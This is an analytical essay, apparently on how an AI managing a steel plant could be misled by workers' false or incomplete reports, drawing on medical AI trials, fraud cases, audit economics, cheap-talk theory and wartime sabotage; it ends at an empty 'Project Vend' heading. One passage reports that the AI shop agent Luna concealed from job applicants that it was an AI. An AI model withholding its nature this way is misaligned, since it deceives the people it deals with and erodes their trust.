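The best-known measurement of how much is lost between people and a language model comes from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, released in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Hua and colleagues report that 1,298 members of the public took part. The models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of the written medical scenarios, but participants who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 per cent.

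That gap of about 60 percentage points combines two kinds of loss. Some participants may have left out or garbled a symptom, so the model lacked the facts it needed. Others may have told it everything and then misunderstood, doubted or ignored a correct answer. The study scored only what participants concluded, so both count as the same failure, and the two percentages alone cannot show how large each loss was. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. Hua and colleagues say more cautiously that it is consistent with such a failure.

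The distinction matters because an AI that runs a plant draws its own conclusions. If a worker doesn't believe there is water in the oil, the AI's diagnosis can still be right, though he may not carry out the instruction that follows. The 60 points are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the loss from bad reporting in that task than to an estimate of it. The participants had an easier job than a plant worker in one respect, because they had the facts in writing and didn't have to put a noise or a smell into words.

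No one appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models. The closest test is one that Hua and colleagues ran in July 2026. It suggests that newer models can still fail to ask for a deciding fact, but it used no real patients and can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a set of hands-on biology tasks, either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results across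 tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers did not measure how accurately the novices described what they saw. Bad descriptions may have caused some failures, but so may clumsiness or the models, which often gave wrong answers in one of the tasks. Forty per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for them to analyse. Information may have been lost as a result, but in the one task for which the researchers checked, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

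The novices also decided when to consult a model and what to tell it, whereas an AI directing the work would ask for a report after every step. The trial therefore shows that willing novices with access to a knowledgeable model may still fail at difficult physical work, but it gives little evidence of how they would do if the AI led the conversation.

### Would a patient AI ask better questions?

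An AI could know more about steel, furnaces and oil than most human supervisors, and it would not get bored or embarrassed by asking a simple question five times. Some evidence from medicine suggests that good questions recover much of what people leave out. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors read the referral letters of 80 new patients and asked about their history. Their diagnosis at that point matched the final one in 66 cases.

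Breda and colleagues tested part of this idea by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google AI. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four pressed for more information. Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the one a clinician had given. The four questioning versions were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate. This score did not depend on whether the user understood or believed the list, so the gain most likely came from the information the questions drew out.

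Versions that followed the standard questions of medical training were right 77.5 per cent of the time, and versions that chose their own questions were right 72.1 per cent of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A plant may therefore get much of the benefit from a fixed list of questions.

The study did not compare the AI with a human interviewer. Clinicians who read the same conversations diagnosed less accurately than the AI, but they could not ask their own questions. The researchers could check the AI's accuracy only for the 1,228 users who reported a clinician's diagnosis.

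In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), another Google system, AMIE, questioned 100 patients by text before their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. Before giving its assessment, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it, a step that would be easy to copy in a plant. But the study had no comparison group and included only English-speaking patients with a single non-emergency complaint.

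Some evidence also suggests that asking more questions is not enough. Hua and colleagues repeated their cases with a short instruction to the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice. All twelve first replies then contained at least three questions relevant to the urgency of the case, up from eight without the instruction. But in the three runs with the simulated vomiting patient, the patient still did not mention the diabetes before the scripted message. In the second bicycle experiment, repairs took about as long with professional repairers as with helpers who had only done the task once and watched a training video. The experiment included only three professionals, so it could have missed a real difference, but knowing more may not save much time on a simple repair.

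Patients also have a stronger motive to answer questions than most workers do, because the illness is their own. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary AI with one that asked for more context, and rated the second as more helpful and efficient. A worker at the end of a shift may be less receptive to ten questions about a tank of oil, and a worker who wants to mislead the AI can answer them all falsely.

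If the worker is cooperative, a short list of questions after each load might be enough. The AI could ask what he heard when the basket went in, how long the noise lasted, whether it was louder than last time, and whether anyone had used water near the tank that day. A worker who can't name a noise can still use the third question to report that it has changed. The last question covers a fact he would probably not have thought to mention.

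## Why do ordinary workers give false reports, and do audits and pay prevent it?

A worker can mislead the AI by mistake, for example by missing the crackle of water in the quench oil. But if he writes "oil normal" without leaving the canteen, he knows he is making it up, though he may wish the AI no harm and just want to save himself a walk.

### Ordinary reasons for a false entry

Checking the tank might take ten minutes and inventing a reading five seconds, so a worker who expects nobody to find out saves time by inventing it. Time pressure increases the temptation. Suppose the AI asks for 20 checks per shift at six minutes each, but loading the furnace leaves the worker only 90 minutes for them. He can do only 15, but if he reports all 20, he avoids questions about the missing five. An AI that adds a check after every fault and never removes any checks will eventually ask for more than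 anyone can do.

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) found the US Army in much the same position. The Army readily passes down requirements whether or not units can meet them all, and untruthful reports were common. Wong and Gerras, both professors at the Army War College, concluded that the Army itself encouraged much of the deception. Everyday examples included fudging a trusted sergeant's weight in his evaluation and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. In discussions, officers described many of the same problems in combat, where one might expect people to take more care. These discussions can't show what share of reports were false. But a War on the Rocks piece also titled *Lying to Ourselves* quotes the study's finding that leaders had become "ethically numb", and a worker in that state may sincerely believe that he keeps an honest log.

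Workers may also hide how fast they could work. In 1952 the sociologist Donald Roy described a machine shop where he had worked among operators on piece rates, which paid them for each part they finished. The operators routinely held back output. On well-paid jobs they stopped at an informal ceiling, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned too much. They also held back on badly paid jobs, where they saw little point in hurrying. An AI that used such workers' logs to estimate how long a job takes would learn the pace they had settled on, even if every entry were true.

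Targets give people a reason to change numbers they have measured. In October 2017 Kobe Steel, Japan's third-largest steelmaker, admitted that staff had fabricated data showing that products met customers' specifications. According to Fortune (2017), the false labels covered about 4 per cent of the aluminium and copper products it shipped in the year to August 2017. Dozens of staff took part, and the practice may have gone back ten years. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the company, after its own inquiry, blamed pressure to meet delivery dates. A worker who finds a batch slightly below specification can avoid delaying the order, and having to explain the delay, by altering one figure.

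Supervisors did not necessarily stop the falsification. Kobe Steel admitted that executives had known about it and ignored it, as Kageyama reported in *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal*. The falsification did not quickly show up as product failures either. The affected goods went to 525 companies, and Fox Business' *Kobe Steel says focus on profit, targets led to scandal* reported that Kobe Steel had confirmed their safety at 474 of them about a month after the scandal broke. Customers often specify more strength than a part needs, so a false certificate can go unnoticed for years. An AI therefore can't assume that a part will break and reveal a false hardness report.

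Workers sometimes sign for checks that nobody did. In April 2024 a worker at Boeing's plant in South Carolina noticed an irregularity in a required test where the wings of the 787 join its body, and told his manager. Boeing's inquiry found that several people had recorded tests they had not done (Johnson, 2024, *The FAA investigates after Boeing says workers in South Carolina falsified 787 inspection records*). The tests should have confirmed the electrical bonding and grounding of the joint, according to the FAA's statement in FLYING's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line*. Boeing's engineers judged that there was no immediate danger to flights. The FAA opened its own investigation and said only that employees "may have" falsified records.

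The Boeing case came to light because a colleague spoke up, and an AI would need to make it easy and safe for workers to do the same.

Outright invention is probably rarer than milder forms of dishonesty. In Daniele Fanelli's review of surveys, about 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating data, but 34 per cent admitted to lesser malpractice such as dropping inconvenient data points. If factory workers are similar, an AI should expect many more rounded numbers and omitted mishaps than reports of checks that were never done.

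### The Soviet planners and their managers

Soviet planners set output quotas for factories and farms, then judged managers largely by the figures they reported. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, used court and Communist Party records to study this system between 1943 and 1962. Missing a monthly plan by one percentage point could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of his basic salary. Many managers made up the shortfall by reporting goods that did not exist, a practice familiar enough to have its own name, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

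In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. By the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to do. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported that it had completed 100.3 per cent of the plan, but it did not reach the target until 15 October. Meanwhile, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew the factory had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

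The false figures were usually modest. In the 16 cases for which Harrison gives the claimed result, the lowest was 100 per cent of the plan and the median was 100.9 per cent. Claiming much more would have been unwise, because planners tended to raise the next quota after a good result. Similarly, if an AI pays a bonus for every load above 50 on the Rockwell scale, workers might report many loads at 51.

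A factory that reports goods it never made also has to deal with the customer, who will notice when they don't arrive. Soviet managers often solved this problem by colluding. In 1958, officials in the Krasnyi Kholm district expected to miss their plan for dairy products, so they told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these products to the state a second time. Both the products and the sales were real, so an inspector who checked a single delivery would have found nothing missing. Workers in the steel plant could do something similar by testing the same hard part twice and recording it as two parts.

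In another fraud, officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch in 1960 gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms promised to deliver in the spring. The state paid the farms 680,000 roubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and under the agreement the farms bought them back on paper for 1.4 million. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, but they could show that they had met the plan, and the procurement office could show that it had bought and sold 2,000 tons. The fraud left traces in the farms' worsening accounts and in the cities where the potatoes never arrived. An AI might find similar traces in its customers' complaints or its steel purchases, which the workers who keep the hardness log may not control.

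Joseph Stalin used separate agencies for statistics, planning, police work and party discipline to find the truth. But local party leaders, who supervised the managers, also needed good figures for their careers and often helped cover up fraud. The authorities encouraged people to denounce fraud but failed to protect those who did from retaliation. In an AI-run plant, a foreman whose bonus rises with output would have the same reason to approve a false log, so his signature should add little to the AI's confidence in it.

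The punishments were severe but rare. After a secret decree in July 1946, courts tried 160 cases of false reporting in less than a year. Most of those convicted went to prison, and four were sentenced to death. But by the summer of 1947 the trials had almost stopped. In later party investigations, about four in five cases ended with a transfer to another post or a milder sanction. Harrison cites work by the economist Jeffrey Grogger suggesting that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity.

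False reporting surged again at the end of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev had promised that the Soviet Union would match American meat consumption, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million in a few years. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, made ambitious promises, and other regions followed. Officials counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces and recorded future deliveries as complete. The scandal broke in January 1961 and Larionov shot himself. The party's investigators later apologised for failing to collate the warnings they had received or tell the leadership about them.

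Harrison's figures cover only detected frauds, and investigators probably picked out the serious ones. Where the records give a size, the average fraud covered 25 per cent of the plan in the court cases and 22 per cent in the party's cases. Former Soviet officials told earlier researchers that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones rare. The economy nevertheless grew steadily in the 1950s, so the planners could run the country using figures they had reason to doubt, though the country lost considerable money and food as a result.

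Harrison also argues that lying was sometimes less harmful than obeying. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more animals to meet his impossible promise, consumers would eventually have been worse off. An AI that demands 60 loads from a furnace built for 40 may be better off with 40 real loads and 20 fictional ones than with 60 that were taken out too soon. It would be better still if workers lost no pay for telling the AI that the target was impossible.

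In market economies too, accounting fraud seems to be more common where pay depends on results. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of about 2,600 companies. Among those with no performance-related pay for senior executives, 6.6 per cent had experienced accounting fraud in the past year. The share was 10.5 per cent where such pay made up to half of executives' total pay, and 15.5 per cent where it made up more. The survey can't show that the pay caused the fraud, since companies that rely heavily on bonuses may differ in other ways.

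### Do people lie more readily to a machine?

Soviet managers lied to officials who could visit them and remember their names. People might feel less ashamed of deceiving an AI, which is less familiar to them.

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018; published in *Management Science* in 2022) tested this idea in two experiments with 848 people. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home. Each successful toss they reported earned them 2 Swiss francs (about $2), and nobody could check their reports. Some reported to an experimenter over Skype, by voice or in writing. Others typed their results into an online form or spoke to an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices.

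An honest group should succeed on about half of its tosses. If people report a share c of their failures as successes, the reported success rate r will be 0.5 + 0.5c, so c = 2r − 1. This formula gives the following results for each way of reporting.

| How people reported | Reported success | Share of failures misreported |
|---|---|---|
| By voice to a person | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| In writing to a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
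| By voice to a machine | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| In an online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as in a call with a person, and a recorded human voice made little difference. They were almost three times as likely to tell a machine as a person that they had succeeded eight, nine or ten times. They reported six or seven successes, which looks less suspicious, about equally often to people and machines. Maréchal and colleagues think this is because people care less about how they look to a machine.

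In the second experiment, people did one round of coin tosses under identical conditions, then chose whether to report another round by form or by call. They split almost evenly. People were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra success they had claimed in the first round, so someone who claimed ten successes was about 20 points more likely to choose it than someone who claimed five. An AI could let workers report either to it or to a person, and more often audit those who choose the AI. But this choice is a weak signal of dishonesty, because many honest workers also find a form more convenient.

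The experiment may exaggerate how much people would lie to a current AI. The automated voice could not hold a conversation, and the researchers had told everyone to expect no follow-up questions. An AI that remembers last week's reading and asks why today's is different may make lying less comfortable. Maréchal and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found no significant difference between reports by telephone and by computer, and another in which a humanlike robot watching people reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. But the experiment may also understate lying at work, because the students had no deadline and no boss, and a worker who resents the AI may feel even less guilt than they did.

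AI tools can also make people less honest when the tools do the reporting for them. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheated more in a die-rolling task when they could delegate the reporting to an AI, especially if they only had to set it a goal such as maximising profit. A worker who asks the assistant on his phone to "fill in the oil checks" may feel less responsible for the result than one who types each entry himself.

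When software allocates the work, people also learn what it responds to. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that some drivers delivering for Amazon near Chicago were hanging phones in trees close to the pick-up points, apparently because the dispatch software favoured whoever seemed nearest. The drivers wanted more deliveries and weren't trying to harm the company. Workers in the steel plant could likewise discover that the AI never questions a hardness of 52, or that it asks fewer questions about entries made before noon.

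Having a person collect the reports might restore some honesty. In the coin experiment, the drop from 23.4 to 7.6 per cent was large even though the person on the call asked no difficult questions. But the AI would then depend on that person to pass the reports on accurately and not take the workers' side.

### How many reports must the AI check?

An audit here is a repeat measurement of a sample of reported facts by someone other than the reporter. Its main use against ordinary lies is deterrence, since even a worker whose report escapes the sample doesn't know in advance that it will. Let

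- p be the chance that the AI audits a given report
- d be the chance that an audit of a false report detects the lie
- F be the penalty when it does
- g be what the worker gains by lying, including the effort and blame he avoids.

If the AI audits a fraction p of reports and an audit detects a lie with probability d, a lie is caught with probability p × d. If the penalty is F, the expected penalty for lying is p × d × F. A worker who cares only about his own gain will be honest if this is at least g, the amount he gains by lying. If a false entry is worth $50 to him, the penalty is $500 and audits detect 80 per cent of lies, then p must be at least 50 / (0.8 × 500), or 12.5 per cent, so the AI would have to check at least one report in eight.

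| Situation | g | d | F | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $50 | 0.8 | $500 | 12.5% |
| Audits often miss the lie | $50 | 0.2 | $500 | 50% |
| The penalty is small | $50 | 0.8 | $100 | 62.5% |
| The penalty is a mild warning | $50 | 0.8 | $50 | Impossible (125%) |
| The worker has little to gain | $10 | 0.8 | $500 | 2.5% |

The value of d depends on what the worker lied about. A hardness reading is easy to audit because the part can be measured again the next day. Water in the oil can also be measured later, unless someone changes the oil first. But if a worker denies that a basket jammed for half a minute on its way to the tank, an auditor who visits the tank later will find no trace of the jam. For such events d is close to zero, and no number of repeat measurements will deter the lie.

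Audits can also punish honest workers. Two honest people may get different readings from the same part, and the oil may pick up water after a worker has truthfully called it clean. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest report with probability e, an honest worker faces an expected penalty of p × e × F. Lying increases the expected penalty by only p × (d − e) × F, so the condition becomes p × (d − e) × F ≥ g. With e at 0.2 and the other figures as in the first row, the AI must audit 16.7 per cent of reports instead of 12.5. The AI could reduce e by allowing for ordinary measurement error before it accuses anyone, but small lies would then get through.

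The timing of penalties also matters. Suppose the AI audits one report in eight, and each false entry has a 10 per cent chance of detection. It audits a month's entries together and can impose the $500 penalty only once, however many lies it finds. A worker who invents 20 entries gains $1,000. His chance of escaping detection is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, so his expected penalty is about $439 and he can still expect to profit from lying. The AI can avoid this by checking soon after each report, before a habit forms, or by increasing the penalty with each lie it finds.

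The calculation assumes workers are more selfish than most people are. In the coin experiment p was zero, so the calculation predicts that everyone would claim ten successes. Yet even on the form, people misreported less than a quarter of their failures. Heavy checking could reduce this honesty. Harrison cites experiments by Schulze and Frank in which monitoring deterred dishonesty but also weakened people's own motivation to be honest. An AI might therefore do better to announce a modest number of random audits than to question every entry.

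### What happened in Gujarat

The best test of such a system took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution might lose the client.

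Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, compared auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent teams. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in the air) and that nearly three quarters were just below it. In the repeat measurements, 59 per cent exceeded the limit and only 19 per cent were just below it. Auditors received about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a full audit cost about 40,000, so many had probably not done all the tests.

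A cluster of readings just inside a limit is suspicious, but it doesn't prove fraud. A plant might clean up just enough to comply, much as an honest worker might stop grinding a part once it meets the specification. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements ruled out this explanation for most of the plants.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. It changed three things at once.

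1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they found.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' visits. The auditors knew about these repeat checks but not when they would happen.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

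Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system cut such false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the reformed plants had simply received better auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest. The reports still clustered a little below the limit, so auditors probably still adjusted some figures.

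The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central pay reduced g in the audit condition, because an auditor no longer risked losing a client by telling the truth. The repeat visits raised p from zero to 20 per cent. The penalty was less definite, at least in the first year, when the researchers paid a flat fee and announced no sanctions in advance. Auditors may still have feared losing their certificates or their place in a well-paid scheme.

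More frequent checking had less effect on its own. In a separate part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues arranged for government teams to inspect a random half of the plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still lay between an inspection and any sanction. More checking (a higher p) achieves little if workers doubt that a penalty (F) will follow.

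The Gujarat government adopted the audit reforms in January 2015, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. An AI could copy much of the design in a steel plant by picking someone at random from another shift to test each load, paying that person the same whether the parts pass or fail, and sending one load in five to an outside laboratory. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring other people's pollution. A furnace operator who reports on his own work has a stake in the result that random assignment can't remove, so the AI should have someone else report on it wherever there are enough staff.

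### Whom can the AI trust to audit?

The researchers in Gujarat could measure the auditors' honesty only because they trusted the engineering colleges. If the colleges had colluded with the auditors, the two sets of readings would have agreed and the auditors' false reports would have looked accurate. An AI that uses one worker to audit another in a small plant takes the same risk, because the two may be friends. Planted parts of known hardness could test an auditor as well as a worker, but someone has to measure their hardness first and keep it secret.

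An outside laboratory is a better choice because it doesn't answer to the workers and could lose other customers if it reported falsely, but someone other than the worker must still choose the sample. Kobe Steel planned to have machines enter more of the data so that staff had fewer chances to alter it. This works only if the machines measure the right thing and nobody can interfere with them.

Penalties may be harder to arrange than audits. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and nearly one plant in ten had lost its utilities for some time in the year before the trial. An AI running a small business can withhold a bonus or stop offering shifts, if the law and the owner allow it. A worker can also quit, which limits the penalty F to roughly what he would lose by leaving. If a nearby plant is hiring at the same wage, he may lose less by leaving than the $50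 he gains from a false entry, and then no amount of auditing will meet the condition.

An AI that cannot check workers' reports would have to reduce what they gain by lying. It could stop asking for checks whose results it never uses, set targets that the equipment can meet, and pay the same for a bad reading as for a good one. It could also pay workers for the time a check takes, but a worker who skipped the check and made up the result would still get the money and save the time.

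## How could suspicious or hostile workers mislead the AI?

Giving workers fewer checks to do and realistic targets may stop someone from inventing readings to save himself a walk, but it won't stop misreporting by a worker who distrusts the AI or wants the plant to fail.

A suspicious worker may wonder who owns the plant, what the steel parts are for, or whether the AI will use his reports to replace him. While he decides whom to trust, he answers late and tells the AI only what it asks. A hostile worker has already decided to do harm, but he can continue only as long as he keeps his job, so he has a reason to make most of his reports accurate.

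Suspicious and hostile workers may look alike for weeks, but a suspicious worker might still come to trust the AI if it answers him honestly. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna's reason was that telling them would confuse candidates and put good ones off. A worker who found out later could reasonably wonder what else Luna had left out.

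### Why an omission is harder to expose than a lie

A worker can mislead the AI by leaving something out, which is harder to catch than an outright lie. Someone can test a false hardness reading, but if a worker hears water in the oil and doesn't report it, he hasn't made a claim to check. If the AI later asks about the noise, he can say that he didn't notice it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes theories in which people can withhold information but not lie from theories in which they can say anything. If people can only withhold information, their silence can show that they are hiding something. A seller who could easily prove his goods are sound but doesn't is probably hiding a defect. But the buyer can infer this only if he knows that the seller has the information. An AI can't assume that a worker who doesn't report it heard the oil crackle, because an honest but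 untrained worker might miss 60 per cent of faults.

Suppose the AI puts the chance that a worker is hostile at h, and a hostile worker never reports a fault. If an honest worker misses each fault with probability m, independently of the others, then after n unreported faults the chance that the worker is hostile is h / (h + (1 − h)mⁿ). With h at 5 per cent and m at 60 per cent, one unreported fault raises the chance to only 8 per cent, and five raise it to 40 per cent. But if the worker logs a hardness that is 12 points too high, which an honest worker would do one time in a hundred and a hostile one every time, that single entry raises the chance from 5 to 84 per cent.

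A hostile worker can also hide a few lies among many true reports. If he finds water in the oil on one check in ten but writes "oil normal" every time, nine tenths of his entries are true. An AI that audits one report in eight, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lie in each false report it audits, will catch him about once in every 100 reports. At one check per shift, catching him could take months.

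A hostile worker may not need to lie. If water in the quench oil is making parts soft, he can truthfully report that the furnace probe is overdue for recalibration. An audit would confirm this, and the AI might spend a week investigating the furnace.

A worker who deliberately caused the problem can also blame an ordinary fault. The soft parts have at least four possible innocent causes, and the AI has to spend time ruling out each one. It can't treat the excuse as evidence against him, because honest workers give the same explanations and are often right.

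### How much can a worker with different aims tell the AI?

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can convey when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, the receiver decides what to do, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose a repair in the steel plant could take anything from 0 to 10 hours, with every duration equally likely. The worker knows how long it will take. The AI doesn't, and has to decide how many hours to allow. It wants to allow exactly the right time, while the worker would like an extra half hour to rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, let θ be the time the repair needs, a the time the AI allows and b the extra time the worker wants. In the standard version of the model:

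- the AI's payoff is −(a − θ)²
- the worker's payoff is −(a − θ − b)².

Here b is 0.05. If the AI believed exact figures, a worker who needed 4 hours would ask for 4.5. The AI would learn to subtract half an hour, the worker would learn to add a full hour, and so on, until the figures meant nothing.

Workers can still report rough categories truthfully, because a worker who wants slightly more time than a job needs would have to claim far too much to get it. Suppose he can only call a job short, medium or long, and the AI allows the midpoint of the category he names. A worker whose job lies on the boundary between two categories must be equally happy with either answer, or workers near the boundary would switch. If the job at the boundary needs time t and the worker wants t + b, then t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each category 4b longer than the one below it.

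The lengths of the N categories must add up to 1, so the shortest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This length must be greater than zero, so 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the worker can convey at most three distinct messages.

"Short" then means less than 1 hour 20 minutes, "medium" means up to 4 hours 40 minutes, and "long" means anything more. The AI allows 40 minutes for a short job, 3 hours for a medium one and 7 hours 20 minutes for a long one. A worker with a 4-hour job would like 4 hours 30 minutes. He gets only 3 hours by calling it medium, but the 7 hours 20 minutes he would get by calling it long is even further from what he wants, so he tells the truth.

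*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the average squared error that remains as 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3. The table shows the square root of this, converted to time, as the AI's typical error.

| Extra time the worker wants | b | Most messages possible | AI's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No limit | None |
| 6 minutes | 0.01 | 7 | 34 minutes |
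| 30 minutes | 0.05 | 3 | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 0.12 | 2 | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| 2 hours 30 minutes or more | 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 2 hours 53 minutes |

A half-hour disagreement therefore causes more than twice the error of a six-minute one. When b reaches 0.25, the AI gains nothing by asking.

The AI learns most when the worker reports "short", which doesn't suit him. That report narrows the repair time to a range of 80 minutes, while "long" narrows it only to a range of 5 hours 20 minutes.

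The numbers in the table are upper limits, because the worker and the AI could also settle on fewer categories. The AI might instead ignore everything the worker says, which would leave him no reason to say anything meaningful. Jain and Roy note that both sides do better with more categories, which gives them some reason to settle on the most categories possible. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirms the theorem.

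### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that nobody can verify anything. If the AI can time the repair, or inspect the part that supposedly needed replacing, a false claim may hurt the worker and the limits no longer hold. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the model to senders who have a second channel in which misreporting hurts them. Plants have many such mixtures. For example, a worker can say what he likes about a noise but takes a risk if he invents a hardness reading.

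The model also assumes that the worker knows the true state and cares only about his own payoff. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory studies in which people told the receiver less as their interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but often still told more than it allows. In the paper's own tests, eight language models played the sender. With no hint about the best strategy, they mostly reported the true value plus b, so a receiver who knew b could subtract it and recover the truth. A worker who always adds half an hour out of habit would be just as easy to correct.

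The model's last assumption, that the AI knows b, matters most for hostile workers. If the AI knew that a worker wanted the plant to fail, it could ignore his reports and be no worse off than if he had said nothing. A hostile worker does more damage than a silent one only when the AI mistakes him for a cooperative worker. If he asks for 7 hours for a 2-hour repair and the AI believes him, the plant loses 5 hours.

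What the AI tells its workers can also change b. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who gains from running a larger division. After an optimistic forecast of demand, she wants a larger expansion than headquarters does, so her account of local suppliers and crews becomes less credible, even though the forecast didn't cover either. Similarly, if an AI announces a rush order with a bonus for every load, its workers' reports on the state of the furnace may become less reliable.

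### Sabotage in wartime

In January 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, issued its *Simple Sabotage Field Manual*, a guide to encouraging resistance among ordinary people in enemy territory. Besides physical damage, the OSS recommended methods that needed no tools, such as misunderstanding orders, working slowly, insisting on official channels and giving long, confusing explanations when questioned. It preferred acts that many people could have committed and for which the saboteur had a plausible excuse.

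An AI would find most of this hard to distinguish from ordinary incompetence. A worker who asks it to clarify every instruction may be sabotaging the plant, or may have been given bad instructions. The manual shows what the OSS hoped people would do, but not how much production they disrupted.

Forced labour in Germany is a harder test, because the workers had strong reasons to want the factories to fail. In the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. Yet the armaments ministry's own index of output had roughly tripled since early 1942. Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the ministry chose a starting point that made the increase look larger and claimed too much credit for it, but output still rose a great deal.

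In *Hitler's Foreign Workers*, Ulrich Herbert found little proven sabotage. Foreign workers more often resisted by working slowly, staying away or running off. Their productivity was often below that of German workers, but many of them were hungry, exhausted and new to the job, so we can't tell from the records how much of the gap was deliberate.

At Mittelwerk, a factory in tunnels in the Harz mountains, the SS made prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp assemble V-2 rockets. About 20,000 of the roughly 60,000 people who passed through the camp and its subcamps died. The factory still built more than 5,000 rockets. Survivors described deliberately bad work, and many of the rockets failed, but sabotage was not the only possible cause. According to Michael Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (1995), the V-2 went into production before its design was ready. In tests in 1944,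 many rockets broke up during their descent through the atmosphere, and the engineers struggled for months to find out why. Nobody can now say how many failures sabotage caused, and the engineers at the time often couldn't either.

Surveillance and terror made sabotage extremely dangerous. The SS used informers among the prisoners, and German staff supervised the work and tested components. The SS hanged about 200 prisoners for alleged sabotage, some from a crane in the tunnels while other prisoners had to watch. This number is a poor measure of actual sabotage, because the SS could treat a mistake or the theft of a scrap of material as sabotage, and successful saboteurs left no record.

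Deception could last much longer when the person in charge took part. At Oskar Schindler's armaments factory in Brünnlitz, prisoners produced only one wagonload of live ammunition in almost eight months, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Schindler sent the authorities false production figures to justify keeping the factory open. An AI that relied on a human site manager to supervise its workers could be deceived in the same way.

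The wartime record shows that production can continue despite widespread hostility, but the factories had guards, foremen and inspectors on the spot. An AI that learns about the plant only from its workers has none of these, so hostile workers could probably get away with more. However, workers in an ordinary business can quit, and those who most dislike the AI may do so.

### Project Vend

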